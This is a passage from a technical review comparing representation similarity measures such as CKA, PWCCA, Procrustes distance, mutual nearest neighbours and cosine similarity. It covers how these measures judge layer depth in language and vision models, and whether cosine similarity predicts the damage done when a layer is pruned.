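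Another experiment by Kornblith and colleagues is closer to the question of unused depth. They took a convolutional network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one when measured with CKA. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors, and its accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point. So CKA correctly identified layers that did nothing for the task, in a network where residual addition could not have made the layers look alike.

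### Deleting information that a probe can use

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt used probes, which are classifiers trained on a layer's frozen vectors, to decide which differences between representations matter. They argued that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect function and not to others.

The first test compared pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Such models behave much alike, so corresponding layers should be close. By PWCCA, however, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model, which are three layers away. Procrustes distance placed the counterpart closer only when the same-model layer was four or five layers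 away.

In the second test, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how accurately a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once the truncated layer was further from the original than two models with different seeds are from each other.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
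|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the layer's 768 components remained. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen more than halfway from its initial 80% to the 50% expected by chance.

#### How much each measure counts a weak component

Ding and colleagues explain the difference with two layers that have the same principal directions but different singular values. The squared Procrustes distance between them is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CCA gives a distance of zero however much the singular values differ, as long as they are all nonzero. CKA depends on the products of the two layers' squared singular values, so the largest singular values affect it most.

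The same reasoning applies to the deletion test. If a layer's components have variances $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_p$ and only the top $k$ remain, the definitions give

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\leq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i\leq p}\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad d^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\leq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i\leq p}\lambda_i}}$$

where $d$ is the Procrustes distance after scaling to unit norm. CKA weights a component by its squared variance and Procrustes distance by its variance. PWCCA weights it roughly by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and plain CCA weights all components equally.

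For example, suppose there are 768 components and the $i$-th has variance $1/i$. The table shows how far each measure moves from perfect similarity, with deleted directions counted as zero correlations in PWCCA.

| Smallest components deleted | Variance remaining | 1 − CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | 1 − PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 89% | 0.0005 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 85% | 74% | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
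| 97% | 52% | 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Deleting the smallest 745 of the 768 components removes almost half the variance but lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.987. Deleting only the largest component would lower it to 0.63. BERT's real variances will differ from the ones used here, but as long as they fall steadily, CKA would still change the least of the three measures when the small components are deleted.

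The weighting also helps explain why PWCCA did badly with random seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest that retraining changes the unimportant components most, while the layers of one network tend to preserve them. The residual stream can preserve them because a weak component stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. CCA-based measures give these components a lot of weight, which makes layers of the same network look closely related.

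#### Rank correlations with probe accuracy

Ding and colleagues then turned both tests into a benchmark. For the depth test, they collected all 12 layers of ten BERT models and used the layer with the highest probe accuracy as a reference. They correlated each layer's distance from the reference with its shortfall in accuracy. The deletion test worked the same way, with 14 levels of deletion for each of ten models, repeated for layers 8 to 12. Two more tests compared models on data unlike their training data. The values are Spearman rank correlations, so 1 means that ranking by distance and ranking by functional difference give the same order.

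| What varies | Functional difference | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
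| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA was the best of the three on layer depth and the worst on deleted components. Procrustes distance was close to the best measure on both, and it averaged 0.58 over the six rows, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. This is the main evidence for Procrustes distance as a compromise, and it is fairly weak. CKA leads Procrustes distance on depth by only about 0.015. Ding and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the depth and deletion tests, because the representations come from overlapping sets of models and so are not independent.

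The high correlations in the first two rows are limited evidence for the measures, because probe accuracy changes strongly with depth. Counting the layers between two representations, without using the vectors at all, would probably also give high correlations. In a similar depth test on image classifiers, the correlations for CKA and Procrustes distance were only 0.36 to 0.51. PWCCA could not be used in that test because the layers had more dimensions than there were images.

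Probe accuracy is also only one measure of function. It shows whether a new classifier can extract some information from a layer, not whether the model's later layers use it. In the deletion test, the model never ran on the truncated vectors, so losing 20 or 700 components might change its output much more or much less than it changed the sentiment probe's accuracy.

The fourth row covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. They performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA and Procrustes distance tracked these differences better than CKA did, using only vectors for ordinary sentences. Some of the sensitivity to random seeds that counted against PWCCA in the first test therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

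### Whether similarity falls with the distance between layers

Ding and colleagues compared only a few measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a larger benchmark with 24 measures, 14 architectures and six tests, on networks for text, images and graphs. One of the tests, layer monotonicity, concerns layers within a single network. It assumes that layers further apart should look less alike. For any layers $i \leq j < k \leq l$, a measure $m$ should satisfy

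$$m(i,l) \leq m(j,k)$$

Two layers should be no more similar than any pair of layers that lies between them. For example, layers 2 and 9 should be no more similar than layers 4 and 7. The benchmark measures how often this holds and the rank correlation between dissimilarity and the number of layers separating each pair.

On BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, the rank correlation was 1.00 for PWCCA, 0.99 for Procrustes distance, 0.96 for CKA and 0.64 for SVCCA. PWCCA's perfect score is consistent with its poor results with random seeds. Small components that persist in the residual stream and slowly fade would make similarity high within one network and cause it to fall steadily as layers get further apart.

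#### A test that addition alone would pass

In the idealised network where no layer repeats another, the CKA between layers $i$ and $l$ is $i/l$. Since $i \leq j$ and $k \leq l$, $i/l \leq j/k$, so this network satisfies all the inequalities. Cosine similarity is the square root of the same ratio, so it satisfies them too. Residual addition should therefore produce a perfect score whatever the layers compute.

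Klabunde and colleagues note that skip connections could invalidate the test, and they take vectors only after complete blocks. A vector from inside a block would leave out the information that bypasses the block through the residual connection. The vectors they use are complete, but each still contains the previous one plus an update. The test's assumption can fail inside the blocks, as it does in the checkerboard pattern that Kornblith and colleagues found among attention and feed-forward sublayers.

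Similarity in the residual stream also does not have to decrease steadily with the distance between layers, because a late layer can undo what an early one did. When the representation matrix has one row per token, massive activations that appear early and shrink at the end could make the first and last layers more similar to each other than either is to the middle layers. A test that assumes a steady decrease would give a measure a lower score for capturing this pattern correctly.

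A measure can do well on this benchmark while capturing very little about each layer. The difference in concentricity, one of the 24 measures, reduces each layer to the average cosine between the inputs' vectors and their mean, then subtracts one layer's average from the other's. Two layers could have the same concentricity and arrange their inputs in entirely unrelated ways, yet this measure scored 0.96 on BERT, the same as CKA. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily with depth will do well. So although failing the test may reveal a problem with a measure, passing it is weak evidence that the measure's values are right.

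SVCCA may have scored low because of its variance threshold. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance can differ between layers, so SVCCA may compare subspaces of quite different sizes.

The measures rank differently on image classifiers. On ResNet18, the rank correlation was 0.87 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance, 0.20 for SVCCA and 0.11 for PWCCA. The researchers had to shrink the layers to a common spatial size, and for the more demanding measures they also rearranged the data and used only part of it. They describe this as suboptimal, and it may account for some of the gap between the measures.

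#### Rankings across the six tests

The other five tests compare the last hidden layers of separately trained models. Two correlate dissimilarity with differences in accuracy or in output probabilities. The other three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of models trained on random labels, on inputs that give away the answer, or on altered text. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. It includes a neighbour measure that works like mutual k-NN but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both layers. The last three rows give the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For these rows, the second column gives the area expected from random scores.

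| Test | Random scores | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | PWCCA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer monotonicity | 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Difference in accuracy | 0 | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Difference in outputs | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Giveaway inputs | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
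| Altered text | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

No measure performed best on every test. PWCCA was perfect on the layer test and roughly at chance or worse on the others. Over all tests and datasets, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models, while Procrustes distance ranked in the top half for all three. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, which is closely related to CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of inner products.

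That recommendation is hard to apply to questions about depth. Five of the six tests compare different models at one layer. The sixth compares layers within a model, and in the BERT results above, PWCCA and Procrustes distance both scored slightly higher on it than CKA. The benchmark also omits plain sample-wise cosine similarity and includes only a version that first rotates one layer to match the other.

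The small number of inputs probably explains some of PWCCA's poor results. The film-review validation set has 872 sentences and BERT has 768 dimensions, so even unrelated layers would have a mean squared CCA correlation of about 0.88. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with a validation set more than ten times as large, PWCCA's correlation with differences in BERT's outputs was 0.22, compared with −0.32 on the film reviews. For SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, PWCCA's correlation on MNLI was 0.53, compared with 0.39 for Procrustes distance and 0.08 for CKA. On the film reviews, CKA scored 0.52 for the same model, and PWCCA returned no value. The ranking of the measures therefore depends on the dataset, even for the same model and test.

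The benchmark also includes Procrustes distance with and without scaling each matrix to unit norm. On BERT, leaving out the scaling lowered the monotonicity score from 0.99 to 0.89 but raised the score for detecting random labels from 0.49 to 0.86. The overall size of the vectors evidently reflects how a model was trained, but including it makes the distance less accurate for ordering layers.

### Combining several layers into one comparison

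A more recent approach compares whole stacks of layers. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, convert each layer's table of inner products into the transition probabilities of a random walk from input to input. If $C_l$ is the centred table for layer $l$, $n$ the number of inputs and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the transition matrix is

$$P_l = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T + \alpha_l C_l$$

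with $\alpha_l$ small enough to keep every probability from going negative. They multiply the matrices of several layers together, so that each step of the walk uses a different layer. Then they apply CKA to the products from two networks and call the result AD-CKA, after "alternating diffusion", the name for this kind of walk.

The walk turns out to have a simple interpretation. The rows and columns of a centred table sum to zero, so for two layers

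$$P_2P_1 = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T + \alpha_2\alpha_1\, C_2C_1$$

CKA removes the constant part and ignores scale, so it compares the products $C_2C_1$. A pattern among the inputs therefore counts most when it is strong at all the chosen layers.

Khandait and Gerken also propose a "multi-scale" CKA, which takes several steps with the same layer's matrix. By the same algebra, $t$ steps replace each variance $\lambda_i$ in the CKA formula by $\lambda_i^t$. If one component has ten times the variance of another in both layers, it counts a hundred times as much in ordinary CKA and ten thousand times as much with two steps. Weak components therefore count even less than in ordinary CKA, and the multi-scale version did no better on the language tests below.

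The combined version did better. The table gives rank correlations with differences between models on the film-review dataset. AD-DistCorr is built the same way but uses distance correlation.

| Measure | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, SmolLM2 | Outputs, BERT | Outputs, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Best of the 24 older measures | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
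| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| AD-DistCorr | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

AD-CKA also improved on the hardest tests from Ding and colleagues. Its correlation with accuracy differences was 0.41 on antonyms, where the best older measure had 0.24, and 0.20 on numerical reasoning, up from 0.12. (These appear to be Spearman correlations. The paper's column labels seem to be swapped, since its figures for the older measures match the originals only the other way round.)

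Some of the gain may come from AD-CKA's access to several layers rather than from random walks, since the older measures could use only the last hidden layer. Averaging ordinary CKA over the same layers would help test this. The best choice of layers differed between tests: layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest ones for outputs. If Khandait and Gerken picked the layers after seeing the scores, the results make AD-CKA look somewhat better than it is. Each correlation also rests on only 45 pairs from ten models, so a lead of 0.58 over 0.57 is not meaningful, though 0.74 over 0.57 may well be real.

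The results suggest that earlier layers carry information about a model's behaviour that a comparison of last layers misses. But AD-CKA doesn't produce a better layer similarity heatmap, because it is identical to ordinary CKA when comparing one single layer with another.

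## Nearest neighbours against CKA on whether each depth has its own geometry

CKA heatmaps of language models often contain wide regions of similar layers, which suggests that those layers arrange their inputs similarly. Neighbour overlap can suggest instead that the arrangement differs between layers. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) found that a text's nearest neighbours change with depth inside a language model, but are similar across models at similar relative depths.

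### The same neighbours in different models

They ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer they took the last token's vector and found each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which keeps very long vectors out of every text's neighbour list. They computed mutual k-NN between every layer of one model and every layer of another.

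A text advertising a series on training for ice climbing had seven of the same ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Two random lists would share about 0.05 neighbours on average. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten of the text's neighbours were different from those at layer 10, and six of them were also among its ten nearest at layer 40 of Gemma.

The neighbours at layer 10 seem mostly unrelated to climbing or to each other, but many of them end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature at layer 30. Even if there is one, it would be surprising that two companies' models respond to the same superficial features in the same order.

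Over all the texts, the brightest cells of each heatmap form a diagonal band from the first layers of both models to the last. Similarity along this band is about as high in the middle of the networks as at either end, but the band is sharper in some places than in others. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, the early layers match almost one to one, many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all look fairly similar. The idea that each depth has its own neighbours therefore fits the early layers better than the late ones.

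The match between models is stronger evidence than the change within a model. Adding updates to a residual stream makes distant layers less alike whatever the updates contain, but two separate models have no stream in common. (Several of the 24 are fine-tuned versions of others in the set, but the diagonal also appears between models from different companies.)

A diagonal doesn't require many distinct stages, though. Suppose two models both begin with the features of the last word and gradually replace them with those of the predicted next word. Their neighbour lists would match best at equal fractions of the depth, even though there are only two sets of features.

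### How strong the diagonal is

Wolfram and Schein tested for a diagonal by comparing the average similarity inside a diagonal band with the average outside it. An ordinary t-test gives p-values of at most 0.0000008, but it assumes that the cells of a heatmap are independent. The cells are dependent because those in one row share a layer and neighbouring rows come from similar layers.

The researchers therefore used a block bootstrap. For each pair of models, they built 100,000 scrambled heatmaps from randomly drawn 5 × 5 blocks of the original. These keep the resemblance between neighbouring cells but lose the large-scale pattern. The p-value is the share of scrambled heatmaps whose band stands out at least as much as the original's. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484 with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. The claim that every pair has a diagonal fails if a single pair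 lacks one, so the largest p-value applies to the whole claim without a correction for the number of pairs.

A low p-value means less when the band is wider, and the band widens as the difference in depth between the models grows. For two models of equal depth, the band is only the diagonal. It covers 26% of the cells for Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), and 61% for Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). When the depths are this unequal, the test mostly shows that one model's early layers do not resemble the other's late ones.

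The bootstrap also doesn't test other kinds of text, on which the pattern is less reliable. The pattern generally held for film reviews. When one model was given English book passages and the other was given German translations, the diagonal was weak, and the middle layers had more in common than the early or late ones. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following.

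With 2,048 strings of random characters, the diagonal disappeared. The early and late layers of different models still shared many neighbours because they grouped strings that ended in the same few characters, but the middle layers shared few neighbours. A high neighbour score can therefore come from something as trivial as the last two letters, and a late layer of one model can resemble an early layer of another.

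### Whether the measure explains earlier results

Wolfram and Schein say that most earlier heatmaps compared layers within one model, copies of one model trained from different seeds, or networks that were convolutional or very small. They also list three studies, by Lan et al., Baek et al. and Brown et al., whose similarity measures did not reveal a diagonal.

The measure may not have been the reason, because the projects by Lan and colleagues and by Baek and colleagues seem to differ from Wolfram and Schein's in other ways too. Lan and colleagues studied features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's vectors into simpler parts. Baek and colleagues studied how language models learn knowledge graphs.

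Other methods have also found diagonals. Wolfram and Schein mention that Wu and colleagues found one in 2020 between the base and large versions of BERT. They also mention a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which compared two small models using sparse autoencoders and found that layers at similar depths tended to be more alike. Linear CKA also matched most layers to their counterparts at the same depth in the retrained networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested.

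To separate the effect of the measure from that of the models and texts, one would have to compute mutual k-NN and CKA on the same vectors. The August 2025 version of Wolfram and Schein's paper doesn't do this, but it does vary the number of neighbours, and the diagonal remains even with only one. Wolfram and Schein claim only that mutual k-NN reveals a property that matching layers share, not that it is the correct measure.

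### The order of distances and their size

An input's neighbour list depends only on the order of the other inputs by distance from it, whereas linear CKA depends on the distances themselves. The squared distances between inputs are enough to compute linear CKA, because centring a table of them gives the centred table of inner products multiplied by −2.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this to explain how the measures can part. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the tables of squared distances in two representations, and write

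$$D_B = \phi(D_A) + R$$

Here $\phi$ is a "monotone link", an increasing function applied to every distance, and $R$ is whatever the link does not explain. If $R$ is zero, the two representations put all distances in the same order, so they have identical neighbour lists and mutual k-NN is 1 for every $k$. CKA can still be low if $\phi$ changes the relative sizes of the distances. If the entries of $R$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then for a large number of inputs

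$$\text{CKA}(D_A, D_B) \approx \frac{\text{CKA}(D_A,\ \phi(D_A))}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/s^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of an entry in the centred table $\phi(D_A)$, a measure of how much the distances vary overall. A residual with $\sigma = s/4$ lowers CKA by only 3%. But an input's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours usually differ in distance by far less than $s/4$, so the same residual could replace many of its neighbours.

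#### Two extreme cases

Suppose one layer spreads 2,000 texts over an effective 20 dimensions, and another keeps the order of all distances but shrinks the differences between them until every pair of texts is almost equally far apart. Both layers have the same neighbour lists, so mutual k-NN is 1, but ordinary CKA is only $\sqrt{20/1999}$, or 0.10.

Debiased CKA depends on how the two layers' squared distances are related. If the second layer's squared distances are a constant plus a small multiple of the first layer's, debiased CKA is exactly 1, because leaving out each input's comparison with itself also removes the effect of the constant. It falls below 1 if the relationship is nonlinear.

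For the opposite case, suppose both layers sort the 2,000 texts into the same 20 topics, with 100 texts each. The differences between topics make up 90% of the variance, spread evenly over 19 dimensions. The remaining 10% is spread over 100 other dimensions, and the arrangement of texts within a topic at one layer has nothing to do with the arrangement at the other. Then

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{0.9^2/19}{0.9^2/19 + 0.1^2/100} = 0.998$$

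All of a text's ten nearest neighbours come from its own topic, but which ten is random, so mutual k-NN is about 10/99, or 0.10. A CKA heatmap of many such layers would be one bright block, while a mutual k-NN heatmap would show clear differences between the layers. Both would be accurate, because the topics stay in place while the neighbours within each topic change.

#### Which case is more realistic

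Shi and colleagues checked how much a monotone link explains in practice. They compared 17 vision models with eight language models, 136 pairs in all, on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they first fitted one model's squared distances to the other's by rescaling them and adding a constant. Allowing any increasing function instead typically explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, or less. The models differed in which inputs they placed close together, not just in how they scaled the distances.

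Mutual k-NN is sensitive to small disagreements among close inputs, while CKA mostly reflects the larger distances. This is a likelier reason for the measures to disagree on real models than their different responses to monotone transformations of the distances, which can change CKA but not neighbour lists. That difference probably isn't the main reason. The evidence comes from pairs of vision and language models, so it may not apply to two layers of one transformer.

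#### How local is a neighbour?

With ten neighbours among 2,048 texts, mutual k-NN compares only the closest 0.5% of inputs. Adding texts while keeping $k = 10$ makes the comparison finer. Shi and colleagues measured this on sets of 256 to 16,384 images, using captions for the language models. The median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell even faster, so the score rose from 2.3 to about 14 times chance. The score between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds barely changed.

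When $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the scores for $k = 100$ were within 4% of those for $k = 10$. A mutual k-NN score of 0.4 therefore means little unless $k$ and the number of inputs are also reported. The position of a diagonal is easier to compare between studies than its brightness.

### Why researchers moved from CKA to neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) helped popularise mutual k-NN in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argued that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. They studied differences between models, not depth. In their first attempts, CKA showed only a very weak trend of this kind, even among models trained on the same kind of data. They switched to mutual k-NN because they considered CKA too strict. They suggest that the exact similarity between a model's representations of an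 orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

They also linked the two measures by restricting the sums in CKA to pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. When every input counts as a neighbour, this is ordinary CKA. As they reduced the number of neighbours from 1,024, the trend between vision and language models became clearer. This is decent evidence that the models agree more about close inputs than about distant ones, but it would be stronger if they had chosen the measure before seeing which one gave a trend. Across their 78 vision models, most of the measures they tried correlated highly with each other.

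The choice of token also mattered. When Huh and colleagues used only the last token from each language model, they found no strong match with the vision models, so they averaged over tokens instead. Wolfram and Schein found their diagonals between language models using only the last token.

#### What calibration removes

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling check to these results, calibrating the best match between any two layers of each pair of models. The trend in CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not. They conclude that models converge only on which inputs are near which, and call this the "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis".

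Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration may have removed the trend. Mutual k-NN has the same chance level for every pair of layers, but the chance level of ordinary CKA rises with the layers' effective dimensions. When researchers calibrate the highest score in a grid, they compare it with the highest score from each shuffle. That shuffled score will usually come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, while the real match may be between other layers.

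For example, suppose a small model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.30, and the highest chance level in its grid is 0.10. Subtracting that chance level and rescaling gives a calibrated score of $(0.30 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.22$. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.35, but the highest chance level in its grid is 0.20, at a different layer. Its calibrated score is 0.19, so the ranking reverses. If the chance level at the best-matching layers were 0.05 in both models, calibrating at those layers alone would give 0.26 and 0.32 and keep the original ranking.

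The same thing happened in real model families. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each vision model.

| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration preserved CKA's trend only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster with size than the chance threshold did. It changed the correlations by at most 0.06 for mutual k-NN and for debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero at every pair of layers. When the layers were fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. Whether a measure's trend survives calibration therefore depends partly on whether its chance level is constant, not only on whether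 the measure is local or global.

This does not show that models converge globally. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. Preprocessing had an even larger effect. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a small change in preprocessing mattered far more than the choice between a local and a global measure. When the researchers clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual k-NN. When they only scaled each vector to length 1, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

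A heatmap of one model's layers involves no search for a best match, but CKA's uneven chance level still affects it. If the middle layers have the most effective dimensions, ordinary CKA will exaggerate their similarity more than that of the other layers.

### A case where both measures follow the same curve

Neighbour overlap and CKA sometimes agree about depth. Both show the same two blocks in the speech models discussed earlier, and they give similar curves in a study of six models that process both images and text. In that study, *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared the vectors for an image with those for its text at every layer. Three of the models attach an existing image encoder to a language model, and the other three learn to process images and text together.

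In the models with an attached encoder, CKA between images and text generally started fairly high, fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. In Cambrian, for example, it was 0.43 at layer 1, 0.34 at layer 15 and 0.74 at layer 30. The models that learn images and text together began to change earlier. Mutual k-NN with ten neighbours generally followed the same trends.

The number of inputs affected the CKA values but not the shape of the curve. With samples of 500 image-text pairs instead of 5,000, Cambrian's scores at the three layers rose to 0.47, 0.38 and 0.75, which fits CKA's known bias. Zhu and Wu compared the CKA and mutual k-NN curves by eye, without reporting a correlation coefficient, so their result supports the claim that the two measures agree on large changes with depth, but not that they agree on small differences between neighbouring layers.

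## Cosine similarity against the effect of removing a layer

Many researchers prune language models on the assumption that a model can do without a layer whose output points in almost the same direction as its input, and some use this assumption to explain what the layers do. Deleting a layer and measuring how much worse the model performs tests the assumption directly.

### How cosine became a pruning rule

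Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of contributions from all layers. If there were many contributions and they were independent, dropping one would hardly change the sum. But each layer computes its update from what the earlier layers produced, so a deletion gives every later layer an unfamiliar input. Gromov and colleagues expect this mismatch to be very damaging in general, but mild if the stream changes little across the deleted layers. They measure that change by angular distance:

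$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector of a text's last token as it enters layer $l$. To remove $n$ layers, the method averages this distance over many texts and deletes the block of $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest average. Measuring across the whole block accounts for small changes that add up. A little fine-tuning then "heals" the model. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Models in the Qwen family could lose only about 20%.

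*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer separately and deletes those with the lowest scores. The score, "Block Influence", is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over tokens. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply a similarity score to attention and MLP sublayers as well as whole layers. They found that many attention sublayers had very high similarity and that Llama-3-70B performed about as well without half of its attention sublayers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites a consistent result, in which removing eight attention sublayers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight MLP sublayers lowered it to 0.534. Cosine similarity seems to be an adequate guide for attention, although these figures don't show whether removing different attention sublayers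 would have worked just as well.

Some papers still assume that a layer matters little when its input and output have high cosine similarity. *Speech Block Influence* (2026), which builds on the *ShortGPT* score to prune speech models, states this assumption explicitly. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* cites both early pruning papers to support labelling layers "idle", even though residual addition alone makes the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers high.

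Layers can look redundant on MMLU even when removing them harms the model's performance on other measures. In an early experiment, Men and colleagues removed nine of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a summarisation task, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Removing nine layers from a compressed version of the same model barely changed its MMLU score (43.2 before, 43.4 after), but perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8.

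### Accuracy lost when a layer is gone

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring a layer by the accuracy that a model loses without it. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{A - r}$$

Suppose a model gets 80% on a test with four options per question, and 45% without a certain layer. Guessing would get 25%, so removing the layer cuts the model's margin over chance from 55 points to 20, and the layer's score is $1 - 20/55 = 0.64$. A score of 0 means removing the layer doesn't change accuracy, 1 means accuracy falls to chance, and a negative score means accuracy improves.

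The 66% loss for OLMo's layer 16, which looks unimportant by cosine similarity, is an average of this score over ten datasets. On one of them, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, removing that layer alone leaves the model performing at chance.

To see how typical this is, Hinostroza and colleagues compared the two scores for 28 middle layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia on the same ten datasets. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy after removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing layers that turn the stream further therefore tends to do more damage, as expected if cosine indicates a layer's importance, but the correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of the variation that cosine accounts for, which is 21% in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

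Two choices in the comparison probably lower these correlations. The researchers left out the first two and last two layers as obvious outliers. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, though researchers hardly need a measure to know that those layers matter. They also pooled all ten datasets. A layer's cosine is nearly the same on each dataset, so it cannot explain why the accuracy loss from removing that layer varies between them. Averaging each layer's accuracy loss over the datasets first would show whether cosine finds the layers that matter in general.

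The researchers also used different inputs to measure cosine similarity and accuracy. For four of the datasets, they computed cosines on examples joined into sequences as long as the model accepts, but measured accuracy on each example separately. For the multiple-choice tests, only the cosine prompts listed all the options. I expect these differences to matter less, because the cosines vary little between datasets.

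#### How often the ranking is wrong

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by each score and report that cosine misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure is high partly because it counts any inexact rank as an error, including seventh place instead of eighth. A random ranking would be wrong in 27 of 28 cases on average, or 96.4%. Exact ranks are also unstable when several layers have nearly the same effect on accuracy.

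The rank that cosine similarity gave a layer was substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases. Random ranks would be more than three places off in 77% of cases and more than five places off in 65%, so cosine similarity is probably better than chance. Its errors are still frequent enough to be a problem for anyone who wants to interpret a particular layer.

### How a small change can decide the output

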